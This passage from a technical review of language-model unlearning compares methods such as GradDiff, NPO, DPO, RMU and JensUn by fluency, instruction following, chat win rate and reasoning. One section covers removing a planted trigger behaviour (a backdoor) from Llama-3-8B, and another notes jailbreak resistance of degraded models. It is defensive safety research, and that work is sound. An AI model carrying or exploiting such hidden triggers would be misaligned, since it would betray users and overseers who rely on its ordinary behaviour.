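| 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.3 | 0.0 | 57.2 | 69 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.9 | 43 |

At the lowest rate, the model kept most of the unwanted knowledge and its writing was as varied as before. Slightly more than doubling the rate removed the knowledge but ruined the writing, while the model's MMLU score fell by only six points. A rate between the two may be usable, but a developer would have to find it by trial and error.

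Careful tuning can avoid the collapse but make the unlearning less thorough. *Learning What to Forget* reports a GradDiff model that had a repetition score of 545 after unlearning TOFU authors, against 546 for the original model. But its worst-case score on forgotten questions had fallen by only 39.7 per cent, compared with 95.2 per cent for the paper's own method.

That method multiplies $\log p$ by $p^{\beta}$, which gives the loss a floor of $-1/(e\beta)$ at $p = e^{-1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the floor is at a probability of about 0.14, and below that the gradient reverses and pushes the probability back up. In a test on Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers applied the plain and bounded losses only to the tokens that carried the forgotten facts, which they identified from existing labels. The plain loss reduced the score on forgotten questions by 47.4 per cent and the bounded loss by 90.2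 per cent. Neither made the model repetitive, with repetition scores of 563 and 566 respectively against an original 559.

### How NPO slows the collapse

NPO's weight on the gradient ascent update is easier to follow in terms of $r$, the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. The weight is then

$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

Training starts at $r=1$, and how quickly the weight fades from there depends on $\beta$:

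| Probability relative to the original, r | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | almost 0 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | almost 0 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 10⁻⁵⁰ | almost 0 | 0.00002 | 0.48 |

Ratios this small are common for long answers. A 50-token answer reaches $r=10^{-10}$ when each token's probability falls to 63 per cent of its original value, whereas in a five-token answer each must fall to 1 per cent. With the same $\beta$, the push therefore fades earlier on long passages than on short ones.

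NPO can still cause damage. Its first updates are identical to gradient ascent's, and with a small $\beta$, later updates stay close to gradient ascent's for a long time. NPO also weights each example separately, so examples that are short or hard to unlearn keep changing the shared parameters after others have stopped. A weight near zero stops an example from changing the model further, but it doesn't undo earlier changes or specify what the model should write instead.

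NPO's loss has no upper bound, but this is unlikely to be the main cause of its sensitivity to tuning, though Singh and colleagues also blame it. Unlearning starts at $r=1$ and pushes $r$ down, and even if $r$ rose, the weight could never exceed 2.

Their experiments do show this sensitivity. In the historical events experiment, raising the learning rate from 7×10⁻⁶ to 1×10⁻⁵ cut NPO's repetition score from 412 to 322, compared with 637 for the original model, while worst-case accuracy on the forgotten facts fell only from 11 to 1 per cent. On Phi-3-Mini and the ten public figures, NPO's repetition score was 738, slightly above the original model's 708, but the model still answered about half of the questions it was meant to forget.

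### Training toward a refusal

Training a model to give a fixed refusal avoids a loss with no lower bound, but the first training steps can damage the model. Singh and colleagues traced this damage to the size of the early updates.

Ordinary training on a refusal amounts to minimizing the KL divergence between a target distribution, which gives the refusal's next token a probability of 1, and the model's own distribution. Singh and colleagues replace this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each of the two distributions with their average $M$:

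$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

The JSD cannot exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69, for any one token. Singh and colleagues derive the total gradient with respect to the logits, as a sum of absolute values, when the model gives the refusal token a probability of $q$:

$$\text{KL: } 2(1-q), \qquad \text{JSD: } q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$$

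| Probability of the refusal token, q | KL gradient | JSD gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.0 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.07 |

An ordinary model rarely answers a factual question with "No idea", so unlearning starts near the top of the table, where the KL gradient is almost 300 times as large as the JSD gradient. The retain loss measures how far the model has moved from the original, so its gradient is zero at the start and cannot yet counteract the push toward the refusal. KL therefore makes large changes to the model before the retain loss begins to counteract them. With JSD, the push starts small, and the retain gradient can grow along with it.

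The training curves fit this account. With KL, the forget gradient was large and the retain gradient small early in training, and the quality of the model's replies dropped sharply and never recovered. With JSD, the two gradients stayed similar in size and quality remained stable. Even with JSD, the retain loss rose from 0 to about 0.2 over the first 50 steps, and accuracy on retained questions fell. The model had forgotten the targeted facts by step 100, and its accuracy on retained questions returned to its original level by about step 175.

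The gap in gradient size probably overstates the difference between the two losses. Singh and colleagues trained with AdamW, which rescales each weight's updates by the recent size of its gradients, so the balance between the forget and retain gradients should matter more than their absolute size. Lowering the learning rate also did not fix the problem with KL. In a longer training run, cutting the rate to a third kept the repetition score at 635, but the model could still answer 66 per cent of the questions it was meant to forget, compared with 76 per cent originally.

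### Measures of fluency and their blind spots

The repetition score in these experiments measures how varied the model's word sequences are. It comes from n-grams, runs of $n$ consecutive tokens or words. If $f(g)$ is the share of a reply's n-grams that are identical to $g$, their entropy is

$$H_n = -\sum_g f(g)\log_2 f(g)$$

The score is a weighted average of $H_2$ and $H_3$ over replies to AlpacaEval prompts. Published values reach several hundred, which suggests that researchers multiply the entropy by 100. A reply with 100 different n-grams would then score about 660, and one that repeats a single word would score 0.

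This measure scores random tokens too high. They almost never repeat, so a string of them scores at least as high as good prose, which reuses common phrases. The measure also scores short answers too low. A reply with only ten n-grams cannot score above about 330, even if it is a perfect sentence. When Singh and colleagues asked their NPO model for a snarky one-sentence summary of the film *The Shining*, it replied "The Shining." That reply is useless but not repetitive, yet its entropy is close to that of text that repeats endlessly.

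Perplexity has a different weakness in that it can miss repetition. An evaluator can check the unlearned model's output by measuring the text's perplexity under a second, undamaged model. Random tokens have a very high perplexity, but repeated words do not, because after a few copies of "always" the next one is easy to predict.

A gibberish classifier, a model trained to separate normal text from nonsense, should recognize scrambled words and most loops. But neither it nor a judge that rates only fluency compares the text with the question. A hard case for both is Ye, Zhang and Wu's method, which redirects the model's internal representation of one person to that of another. A model that has "forgotten" the novelist Stephen King this way answers questions about him with facts about Donald Trump. Ye and colleagues report n-gram entropy virtually identical to the original model's, which accurately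 reflects fluency but does not show that the answers are false.

A judge asked about relevance catches replies on the wrong subject but may miss false statements about the right one. The table below shows what to expect from each measure, based on how it works.

| Output | n-gram entropy | Perplexity under a second model | Gibberish classifier | Judged fluency | Judged relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
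| One word repeated | flags it | misses it | usually flags it | flags it | flags it |
| Random tokens | misses them | flags them | flags them | flags them | flags them |
| Clear English, wrong subject | misses it | misses it | misses it | misses it | flags it |
| Good but very short answer | wrongly flags it | may wrongly flag it | accepts it | accepts it | accepts it |
| Fluent leak of the forgotten fact | misses it | misses it | misses it | misses it | misses it |

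Averages can also hide these failures. Li, Wang and colleagues report a utility score for TOFU that combines the benchmark's model utility and a fluency measure as a harmonic mean. After NPO, the score fell from 0.71 to 0.58 on a 1B model and from 0.73 to 0.70 on an 8B model. The combined score does not show whether the models lost knowledge or fluency.

### Fluency near the forgotten subject

*CRISP* measures fluency and relevance separately on harmless prompts close to the forget set. It introduces a method that uses sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. The method selects features that are much more active on the unwanted text than on harmless text from the same field, and trains the model to suppress them. Two other losses keep the model's activations close to those of the original model, one on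 harmless text and the other on 20 short explanations of basic concepts in the field.

Ashuach and colleagues used 100 prompts per subject for the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. Claude Sonnet 4 rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for fluency and for whether it stayed on the intended concept. They also tested models that had unlearned Harry Potter. Each cell gives the average fluency score followed by the concept score.

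| Subject and model | Original | ELM | RMU | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.24 / 1.77 | 0.25 / 1.24 | 0.56 / 1.58 | 0.77 / 1.58 |
| Biology, Gemma-2-2B | 1.07 / 1.78 | 0.14 / 1.20 | 0.76 / 1.63 | 0.92 / 1.63 |
| Cybersecurity, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.27 / 1.43 | 0.99 / 1.40 | 0.68 / 1.23 | 1.14 / 1.49 |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma-2-2B | 1.05 / 1.46 | 0.76 / 1.36 | 0.64 / 1.23 | 0.81 / 1.28 |
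| Harry Potter, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 / 1.52 | 0.26 / 1.14 | 0.82 / 1.44 | 0.64 / 1.38 |
| Harry Potter, Gemma-2-2B | 0.64 / 1.46 | 0.10 / 0.80 | 0.42 / 1.42 | 0.68 / 1.44 |

The clearest case of damage that MMLU missed occurred when RMU was used to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge in Llama. The model scored 61.15 per cent on MMLU both before and after unlearning, but its fluency on nearby subjects fell by almost half. Unlearning biology with RMU lowered Llama's MMLU score by less than two points and its fluency by more than half.

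Fluency usually fell by a larger proportion than the concept score. Damaged models often stayed on topic but wrote badly, as the Gemma model did in its list of carcinogens. ELM's results are surprising because its training includes a term meant to preserve fluency. That term did little to preserve it on biology or Harry Potter, though ELM was more fluent than RMU on cybersecurity.

CRISP had the highest fluency of the three methods in five of the six cases, and RMU beat it in the other. Small gaps in the table mean little, because the standard error of a 100-prompt average could be as high as 0.1 if each prompt produced one continuation. The 0.21 gap between CRISP and RMU on Llama and biology could be partly chance, but RMU's loss of 0.59 on cybersecurity is too large for chance to explain.

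The comparison may also favour CRISP. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the test prompts, graded the continuations and generated the short explanations used in CRISP's training, so that training may have taught the model a style that Claude rates highly. Ashuach and colleagues chose each method's settings from 200 candidates by accuracy on the forgotten subject, related knowledge and MMLU, without considering fluency. Some of the rejected settings for RMU and ELM might have produced more fluent text.

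### Repetition on ordinary prompts

AlpacaEval prompts have no particular connection to the forget set, so repetition in the responses means the damage has spread beyond the forget set. The table lists MMLU accuracy and the repetition score for three experiments. Singh and colleagues ran the experiment on historical events, and the other two come from *Learning What to Forget*.

| Method | Historical events, Llama-3.2-3B | TOFU authors, Llama-3.1-8B | Public figures, Phi-3-Mini |
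|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.6% / 637 | 66.6% / 546 | 70.1% / 529 |
| GradDiff | 57.5% / 442 | 66.1% / 545 | 69.2% / 514 |
| DPO | 58.5% / 628 | 64.3% / 533 | 69.7% / 523 |
| NPO | 57.6% / 447 | 66.2% / 551 | 68.1% / 543 |
| SimNPO | 57.7% / 101 | 65.8% / 541 | 68.8% / 529 |
| RMU | 49.6% / 618 | 65.3% / 540 | not tested |
| JensUn | 57.7% / 625 | 65.3% / 236 | 70.2% / 523 |

Repetition scores are comparable only within a study. Before unlearning, Phi-3-Mini scores 708 in Singh and colleagues' work and 529 in *Learning What to Forget*, probably because the replies differed in length.

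Within each study, MMLU scores predicted repetition poorly. On the historical events, four methods had MMLU scores within 0.2 points of one another but repetition scores ranging from 101 to 625. RMU had the lowest MMLU score apart from plain gradient ascent, yet its replies were nearly as varied as the original model's. On TOFU, RMU and JensUn both scored 65.3 per cent on MMLU, but their repetition scores were 540 and 236, respectively.

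No method consistently preserved or damaged fluency and coherence across the three experiments. SimNPO had the worst score in the table on the historical events but scored close to the original model in the other two experiments. JensUn scored close to the original model except on TOFU, where its score fell by more than half. *Learning What to Forget* tuned every method extensively, which may explain SimNPO's better scores, but its final evaluations are single runs.

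JensUn may collapse on TOFU because its training target repeats "No idea" to match the length of each answer, though nobody has tested this explanation. TOFU answers are full sentences, so they take many copies. The answers about historical events are a few words long and need hardly any repetition, and Singh and colleagues found looping refusal words in only 0.8 per cent of 4,000 replies to questions related to those events. The texts about public figures are also long, but they are plain paragraphs, so the model may have learned to repeat itself only in that format, not in conversation.

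The retain loss can also contribute to low repetition scores. Singh and colleagues varied its weight in GradDiff while keeping the forget loss fixed. At the highest weight, the model's accuracy on the facts it was meant to forget fell only from 76 to 67 per cent. Its MMLU score was slightly above the original model's, but its repetition score was 265, the lowest of any GradDiff setting in that sweep.

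Too much forgetting cannot explain that result. The retain set's answers are only a few words long, and heavy training on them may have taught the model to give very short replies to everything. The model fitted the retain questions strongly, and its accuracy on them rose from 52.6 to 84.4 per cent. The forget loss still matters, since SimNPO uses the same kind of retain loss as GradDiff but scored far lower.

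### Fluent answers that still leak

A model can pass every fluency test and still fail to forget what it was meant to unlearn. Li, Wang and colleagues asked a TOFU model what language one of the forgotten authors writes in. The reference answer was that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the model's answer was still "She mainly writes in English."

The model appeared to have forgotten when judged by the usual measures. The probability of the reference answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06. ROUGE-L had fallen from 1.00 to 0.20 because the new reply shares only a few words with the longer reference. Singh and colleagues give a simpler example of ROUGE's weakness. Against the reference "The capital of France is Paris", the false answer "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83, while the correct answer "Of France, Paris is the capital" scores 0.17.

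Li, Wang and colleagues attribute the leaks to what they call the squeezing effect. Probabilities must add up to one, so lowering the reference answer's probability raises the probability of other outputs. As the gradient above shows, gradient ascent raises other tokens' logits in proportion to their current probability, so the most likely alternatives gain most. These are often paraphrases of the reference answer.

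Suppose the reference wording has a probability of 70 per cent, a paraphrase has 20 per cent, and a thousand other continuations share the remaining 10 per cent equally. One large gradient ascent step, with a step size of 5 applied directly to the logits, lowers the reference wording to about 20 per cent and raises the paraphrase to 68 per cent, but raises the other thousand combined to only about 13 per cent.

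To test the idea, Li, Wang and colleagues collected many answers from the original model and sorted them by likelihood. An LLM judge found that the likeliest answers were closest in meaning to the reference. NPO's answers were nearly as close, and much closer than those of a model retrained without the author data. During training, both gradient ascent and NPO at first raised the probability of the likeliest alternatives. Gradient ascent later destroyed those alternatives too. NPO's gentler updates protect fluency, but they also left the alternatives in place, which helped the paraphrases survive.

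Their remedy suppresses the model's most likely alternatives along with the reference answer. One version does this for individual tokens, and the other samples whole answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. In their test on Llama 3.1 8B, the judge rated both versions above the baselines for naturalness and for distance from the original answers, although suppressing every plausible answer might seem likely to produce more gibberish.

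## Instruction following, reasoning and chat quality

A model can write fluent, relevant sentences and still fail to do what the user asked or get an easy calculation wrong. Instruction following means meeting the demands in a prompt, such as a word limit or a required format. Reasoning means working out an answer in steps from the information given. Chat quality is how useful, clear and complete a reply is.

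A model can keep one of these abilities and lose another. For example, given the prompt "A baker sells rolls in bags of 6 for £4. What do 30 rolls cost? Answer in exactly two sentences and use no commas.", a model could give the correct price, £20, but ignore the instructions about sentences and commas.

| Reply | Follows the instructions? | Right price? | Good reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 rolls fill 5 bags. At £4 a bag they cost £20. | yes | yes | yes |
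| The 30 rolls fill 6 bags. At £4 a bag they cost £24. | yes | no | no |
| Well, 30 divided by 6 is 5 bags, and a bag costs £4. Multiply the two. The rolls cost £20. | no | yes | mostly |
| It is £20. It is £20. | yes | yes | no |

The last reply explains nothing and repeats itself, but it would still pass automatic checks of whether it followed the instructions and gave the right price. A multiple-choice version of the question would show only whether the model ranks £20 above the other prices listed.

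### What the written tests measure

The four common written tests cover different parts of this, and each leaves something out.

| Test | What it captures | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Whether a reply meets instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a banned word | Whether the reply is true, relevant or even readable |
| GSM8K | Whether several steps of school arithmetic end in the right number | Whether the steps make sense, and other kinds of reasoning |
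| MT-Bench | A judge's grades for replies in 80 two-turn conversations, some of them about maths or coding | Longer conversations, and failures that disappear in an average over varied tasks |
| AlpacaEval | A judge's preference between two models' replies to a single request | Follow-up questions and, for the most part, long chains of reasoning |

IFEval's strict scoring checks the reply exactly as the model wrote it. Its loose scoring also accepts replies that pass after removing extras such as an opening line or the asterisks that mark bold type. Neither checks whether the reply makes sense, so a model that writes only nonsense can still score above zero. For example, "@nate" repeated five times would satisfy an instruction to avoid commas.

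GSM8K scores are more informative alongside scores on MathQA, a multiple-choice test. If a model's GSM8K score drops sharply while its MathQA score stays about the same, the model has probably lost the ability to write out a solution rather than its mathematical knowledge. A GSM8K score can also fall because the model puts its answer in a part of the output that the scoring program doesn't check.

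### Twelve methods on one forget set

Fan and colleagues ran all twelve methods from the earlier table on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with WMDP's biosecurity text as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. They trained for 125 steps with four examples per step, and searched learning rates from 1×10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁵ and retain weights from 1 to 5. They took settings for some methods from an earlier study, so the methods may not have been tuned equally well.

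They measured utility with two averages, one over the multiple-choice tests (MMLU, TruthfulQA and MathQA) and one over the written tests (IFEval and GSM8K).

| Family | Best balance of forgetting and utility | Main finding on utility |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | SimNPO | NPO's multiple-choice average is similar to RMU's, but its written average is far lower |
| Representation | RMU | TAR, a more robust relative of RMU, does markedly worse on the written tests |
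| Rejection | DPO | DPO's written scores are comparable to the original model's, while IDK+AP loses much more utility |

NPO scored 14 points lower than RMU on MMLU, so the two match only loosely on multiple-choice performance. Fan and colleagues attribute NPO's much lower written average to over-forgetting, which damaged the model's ability to generate text. The low average therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost its ability to do arithmetic.

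Greater forgetting does not clearly explain why NPO did more damage than RMU. The two models scored almost the same on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, at 0.28 for NPO and 0.27 for RMU, so they had forgotten about equally by that measure. NPO appeared to forget more when Fan and colleagues checked whether written answers implied the correct ones, but gibberish also counts as forgetting on that check because it implies nothing. The logits they examined suggest damage instead, because NPO had pushed meaningless tokens above every plausible answer.

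NPO+IRM, a method in the divergence family, tries to keep unlearning stable under later training. Fan and colleagues gave it 48 GSM8K problems at every step for that purpose, so its GSM8K score reflects practice on the same kind of problem and can't show how well unlearning by itself preserves reasoning.

### The price of robustness

TAR builds on RMU by training the model against simulated attempts to restore the forgotten knowledge. It resists such attempts better than RMU does, but Fan and colleagues found that its utility on written tasks was markedly lower. This drop had gone unnoticed because earlier work measured TAR's utility only with multiple-choice tests.

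Singh and colleagues got worse results with NPO+SAM, another method designed to resist relearning, when they used it to remove facts about the five historical events from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. After 400 steps, a judge preferred the unlearned model's replies to the original model's only 10 per cent of the time. The unlearned model also failed to resist relearning, as further training raised its accuracy on the forgotten facts from 15 to 58 per cent. They had trouble tuning NPO+SAM for this task, so these results may reflect their settings more than the method.

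An unlearned model can also seem robust because it writes too poorly to reveal much. Without any special protection, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO resisted jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's defences) better than the representation methods did. Fan and colleagues suggest that this may be because GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO had degraded the models' ability to generate text.

Compressing unlearned models can also change how the methods compare. When Fan and colleagues stored the weights at 4 bits, the representation and rejection methods lost utility on both MMLU and GSM8K, while the divergence methods barely changed. RMU's MMLU score fell from 0.60 to 0.56, while NPO's stayed at 0.46. RMU still scored much higher, but a developer who plans to ship a compressed model should run the written tests on that version.

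### Why DPO looked ordinary on MMLU

Fan and colleagues found that DPO's IFEval and GSM8K scores stayed comparable to the original model's. They also confirmed that its MMLU scores were not clearly better than those of the divergence methods, which is why researchers had generally seen no utility advantage in DPO.

NPO is DPO without the refusal, so comparing the two comes close to testing what a replacement answer contributes. Both methods train the model away from its old answers to forget-set questions, but DPO also trains it to prefer a refusal written as a well-formed sentence. It makes sense that a model trained with DPO would keep writing well-formed sentences.

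The comparison has two weaknesses. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the forget text as questions and answers for the rejection methods but used the plain text for NPO, so the methods differed in training format as well as loss. The rejection methods also left the models noticeably better at WMDP's multiple-choice questions than NPO did, so part of DPO's advantage may come from having changed the model less.

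The ranking of families also depends on how one combines the scores. Fan and colleagues calculate overall utility as the mean of the multiple-choice average and the written average, so IFEval and GSM8K each count for a quarter of the total, and MMLU, TruthfulQA and MathQA for a sixth each. When this measure is considered together with forgetting, the representation methods generally rank above the rejection methods, and the divergence methods come last. A ranking based mainly on forgetting would be different, because the divergence methods generally forgot best.

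### The DPO warm start

IDK+AP also trains the model to refuse forget-set questions, but it lost much more utility than DPO. Fan and colleagues attribute this to its stricter loss. The two losses differ most clearly in how strongly they update the model as training continues.

Let $m$ be the amount by which the refusal has gained on the true answer since unlearning began, in log-probability. The strengths of the two pushes are

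$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial m}\right| = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta m}}, \qquad \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\mathrm{IDK}}}{\partial \log p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right| = 1$$

DPO's push starts at one half and weakens as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the true answer. If the refusal becomes a thousand times as likely as before and the true answer a thousand times less likely, $m$ is about 13.8, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the push drops to 0.20. A refusal that started at a probability of one in a trillion would then be at one in a billion, so the model would still almost never give it. The refusal loss in IDK+AP doesn't depend on how much the refusal's probability has risen from its starting value, and it keeps pushing until the refusal is nearly certain.

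To test their explanation, Fan and colleagues trained a model with DPO for a few passes through the data and then switched to IDK+AP. The combination preserved more utility than IDK+AP alone and still unlearned effectively. Developers of chat models usually do the reverse, training on example answers first and then using DPO. Fan and colleagues think the order matters here because refusals are so far from what the original model would write, and DPO makes the shift more gradual.

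This agrees with the gradient analysis by Singh and colleagues, who traced lasting damage to large early updates toward an unlikely refusal. If DPO has already made the refusal more likely, training with the stricter loss starts with smaller updates.

The test doesn't establish the cause, though. Fan and colleagues report the result as a change in overall utility and forgetting, so it is unclear whether the model recovered instruction following, arithmetic or multiple-choice accuracy. The training data could also have contributed. If every question in training ends in a refusal and the retain set is plain encyclopedia text, the model may learn to refuse questions in general. DPO used the same reformatted questions without the same loss of utility, so the data alone can't explain the damage.

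### IFEval after removing a planted behaviour

Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *RapidUn*, used IFEval in an unusual setting, the removal of a behaviour rather than a body of knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on data in which certain trigger phrases led to irrelevant science-fiction text, then tried to remove this behaviour with about 40 bad examples and about 120 clean ones. The losses resemble those used to remove knowledge.

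RapidUn estimates how strongly each example influences the others. It trains most strongly against bad examples that support the unwanted behaviour without affecting the clean ones. LoReUn instead sets this strength by each example's loss. Zhao and colleagues call the third method gradient ascent, but it also trains on the clean examples, so this report calls it GradDiff. All three methods train small added matrices and leave the original weights unchanged.

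| Method | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose |
|---|---|---|
| RapidUn | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| LoReUn | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| GradDiff | 0.70 | 0.76 |

These scores are the shares of individual instructions followed. IFEval has about 830 instructions, so each strict score has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points. The gap between RapidUn and LoReUn is well within that, but GradDiff's six-point shortfall is probably real. The shortfall barely showed in perplexity on clean text, which in the main experiment was 44.6 for RapidUn and 45.3 for GradDiff, a difference of less than 2 per cent.

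The scores rank the three methods against one another. Measuring how much instruction following each method removed requires a comparison with the model's score before unlearning, which the planted data may have changed. The setting was also gentle, because the clean examples were instructions with good responses. Training on them practises the skill that IFEval tests, unlike training on the Wikipedia text used with WMDP.

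### How a win rate works

Singh and colleagues measured chat quality by giving AlpacaEval requests to the unlearned and the original model. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored both replies from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The higher score wins, and a tie counts as half a win:

$$\mathrm{WR} = \frac{W + \tfrac12 T}{W + L + T}$$

Here $W$, $L$ and $T$ are the unlearned model's wins, losses and ties.

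The table gives MMLU accuracy followed by the win rate after two models unlearned the historical events.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3-Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.6% / 50% | 63.4% / 50% |
| GradDiff | 57.5% / 22% | 60.7% / 33% |
| DPO | 58.5% / 42% | not reported |
| NPO | 57.6% / 27% | 62.7% / 31% |
| Refusal with KL loss | 58.1% / 36% | not reported |
| RMU | 49.6% / 37% | 62.5% / 47% |
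| SimNPO | 57.7% / 10% | 58.2% / 6% |
| JensUn | 57.7% / 48% | 59.9% / 51% |

A developer who used MMLU to choose among the Phi-3-Mini models would pick the wrong one for chat. NPO lost less than a point of MMLU accuracy, but the judge preferred its replies only 31 per cent of the time. JensUn lost 3.5 points, but its replies were as good as the original model's. On Llama, RMU lost ten points on MMLU and NPO lost two, yet RMU's replies did better with the judge.

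Chat quality can also fall before a model has forgotten much. In one GradDiff run on Llama with a lower learning rate, the model's win rate had fallen to 26 per cent when it could still answer 42 per cent of the questions it was meant to forget, down from 76 per cent. Its MMLU score was 59.9 per cent, slightly above the original model's.

Longer training makes some methods worse but not others. Increasing the number of steps from 200 to 400 lowered GradDiff's win rate on Llama from 22 to 15 per cent, while RMU's barely changed and JensUn's rose from 48 to 53 per cent.

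### Noise, ties and what the judge rewards

A win rate is an estimate from a limited number of requests. If $w$ and $t$ are the shares of wins and ties among $n$ comparisons, its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{w + t/4 - \mathrm{WR}^2}{n}}$$

Singh and colleagues used 300 requests for their main results and 100 for the others. With no ties, the standard error of a win rate near 50 per cent is about 3 points for 300 requests and 5 points for 100. JensUn's win rates of 48, 51 and 53 per cent are therefore all compatible with no change, and the one-point gap between RMU and the KL refusal method on Llama is too small to show a difference between them.

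They scored several of the Llama models with both sample sizes, which shows the noise directly. NPO's win rate was 27 per cent with 300 requests and 20 per cent with 100, while GradDiff's was 22 per cent and 18 per cent. RMU, SimNPO and JensUn changed by only a point. Differences of this size are small next to the large gaps in the table, but they could easily reorder two methods with close scores. The formula also leaves out variation between unlearning runs.

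Ties affect how one should read the number. Consider two models that both have a win rate of 45 per cent over 300 requests:

| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks on one request in ten | 0 | 270 | 30 | 45% | 0.9 points |
| Differs a little everywhere | 135 | 0 | 165 | 45% | 2.9 points |

The first model is almost certainly damaged, because its win rate is nearly six standard errors below 50 per cent. The second may be as good as the original. The win rate alone doesn't show this difference, so evaluators should also report the counts of wins, ties and losses.

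A win rate also doesn't measure how badly a model loses. A reply graded 7 against the original's 8 counts as a loss, and so does a reply graded 1. If the original model also does badly on a request, gibberish may be scored as a tie.

The judge's biases can also affect the scores. Singh and colleagues instruct it to reward detail, which could favour longer replies over short ones that serve the user just as well. They also tell it not to let the order of the replies affect its scores, but scoring each pair in both orders would be a stronger safeguard. In their human check, six people agreed closely with the judge on whether a reply contains a particular fact. This gives little assurance about its general grades for helpfulness, which is a different task.

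### Reasoning after unlearning

Singh and colleagues' supplementary results contradict their argument that their win rate already measures reasoning and truthfulness. They leave separate tests of those abilities out of their main comparison, but they ran BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, after removing knowledge of the ten public figures from Phi-3-Mini.

| Method | Forgotten people, accuracy (%) | MMLU (%) | Win rate (%) | BBH (%) |
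|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.0 | 63.4 | 50 | 37.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.3 | 57.2 | 1 | 0.0 |
| GradDiff | 22.3 | 61.6 | 42 | 7.3 |
| DPO | 48.2 | 61.9 | 20 | 31.6 |
| NPO | 55.4 | 62.8 | 48 | 32.8 |
| SimNPO | 54.2 | 62.6 | 47 | 38.1 |
| Rejection tuning | 89.1 | 63.4 | 48 | 40.5 |
| JensUn | 16.3 | 63.2 | 52 | 38.5 |

GradDiff lost four fifths of its BBH score but less than two points on MMLU, and its win rate of 42 per cent suggests a modest loss of chat quality. DPO's BBH score fell by only six points, but the judge preferred its replies just 20 per cent of the time. A developer's choice between the two would therefore depend on whether they tested only chat or only reasoning.

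AlpacaEval consists mostly of everyday requests, which a model can answer acceptably without the step-by-step work that BBH demands. That probably explains how GradDiff kept a fair win rate. But GradDiff's BBH score may exaggerate its loss of reasoning. Gradient ascent scored exactly zero, which suggests that the evaluators marked written answers, since ranking listed options would have produced some correct ones by chance. A model that found the right answer but gave it in the wrong format might then get no credit. Reading a sample of GradDiff's answers would show whether the reasoning or only the format had failed.

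Rejection tuning, which trains on refusals without a retain set, scored almost three points above the original model on BBH. Learning to refuse seems unlikely to improve reasoning, so a drop of three points may not reflect a change in reasoning ability either.

The column for forgotten people shows how much each method removed. Rejection tuning preserved everything largely because it removed almost nothing, and models trained with NPO and SimNPO could still answer about half of the questions they were meant to forget. Among the methods that removed most of the material, JensUn preserved the model's reasoning score, while GradDiff lowered it.

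The learning rate affected methods differently. Raising DPO's learning rate in two steps lowered its BBH score gradually, from 36.6 to 35.9 and then 31.6, as the model forgot more. Gradient ascent's score fell from 34.3 to zero when its learning rate slightly more than doubled. GradDiff scored 7.3 and 4.8 at the two rates tested, so any learning rate that preserves the model's reasoning must lie outside that range.

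Given its low win rate, DPO's good scores on IFEval and GSM8K are not enough to show that it preserves chat quality. Fan and colleagues' DPO model kept both scores after forgetting biosecurity text, but the DPO model that forgot public figures gave replies the judge usually disliked. Those replies were not repetitive, since the model's repetition score was slightly better than the original's. Its TruthfulQA score fell from 46.7 to 33.1 per cent, so it may have become less accurate. It may also have refused ordinary requests, but Singh and colleagues counted stray refusals only for JensUn.

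### Reasoning traces, code, tools and longer conversations

BBH and GSM8K need only short solutions, but newer reasoning models may write thousands of tokens of working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. With a 0.1 per cent risk of derailment per token, most 200-token replies finish without derailing, as calculated earlier, but less than 1 per cent of 5,000-token traces do. Reasoning models often correct their own mistakes, so the real share should be much higher. Still, damage too slight to affect a short chat reply could matter in a long trace.

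Unlearned knowledge can also reappear in a model's reasoning trace. A model might state a hazardous fact there and then refuse in its final answer. Unlearning then has to change the trace as well, without harming the model's ability to reason. Fan and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Changsheng Wang and others on forgetting reasoning traces while preserving reasoning skills.

There is less evidence on other everyday uses. Fan et al., Singh et al. and Zhao et al. did not test whether unlearned models can still write working code, use tools or hold a conversation over several turns. Singh et al. leave multi-turn conversation to future work. Doshi and Stickland's MT-Bench averages include some coding questions and second-turn replies, but don't show how the model did on either.

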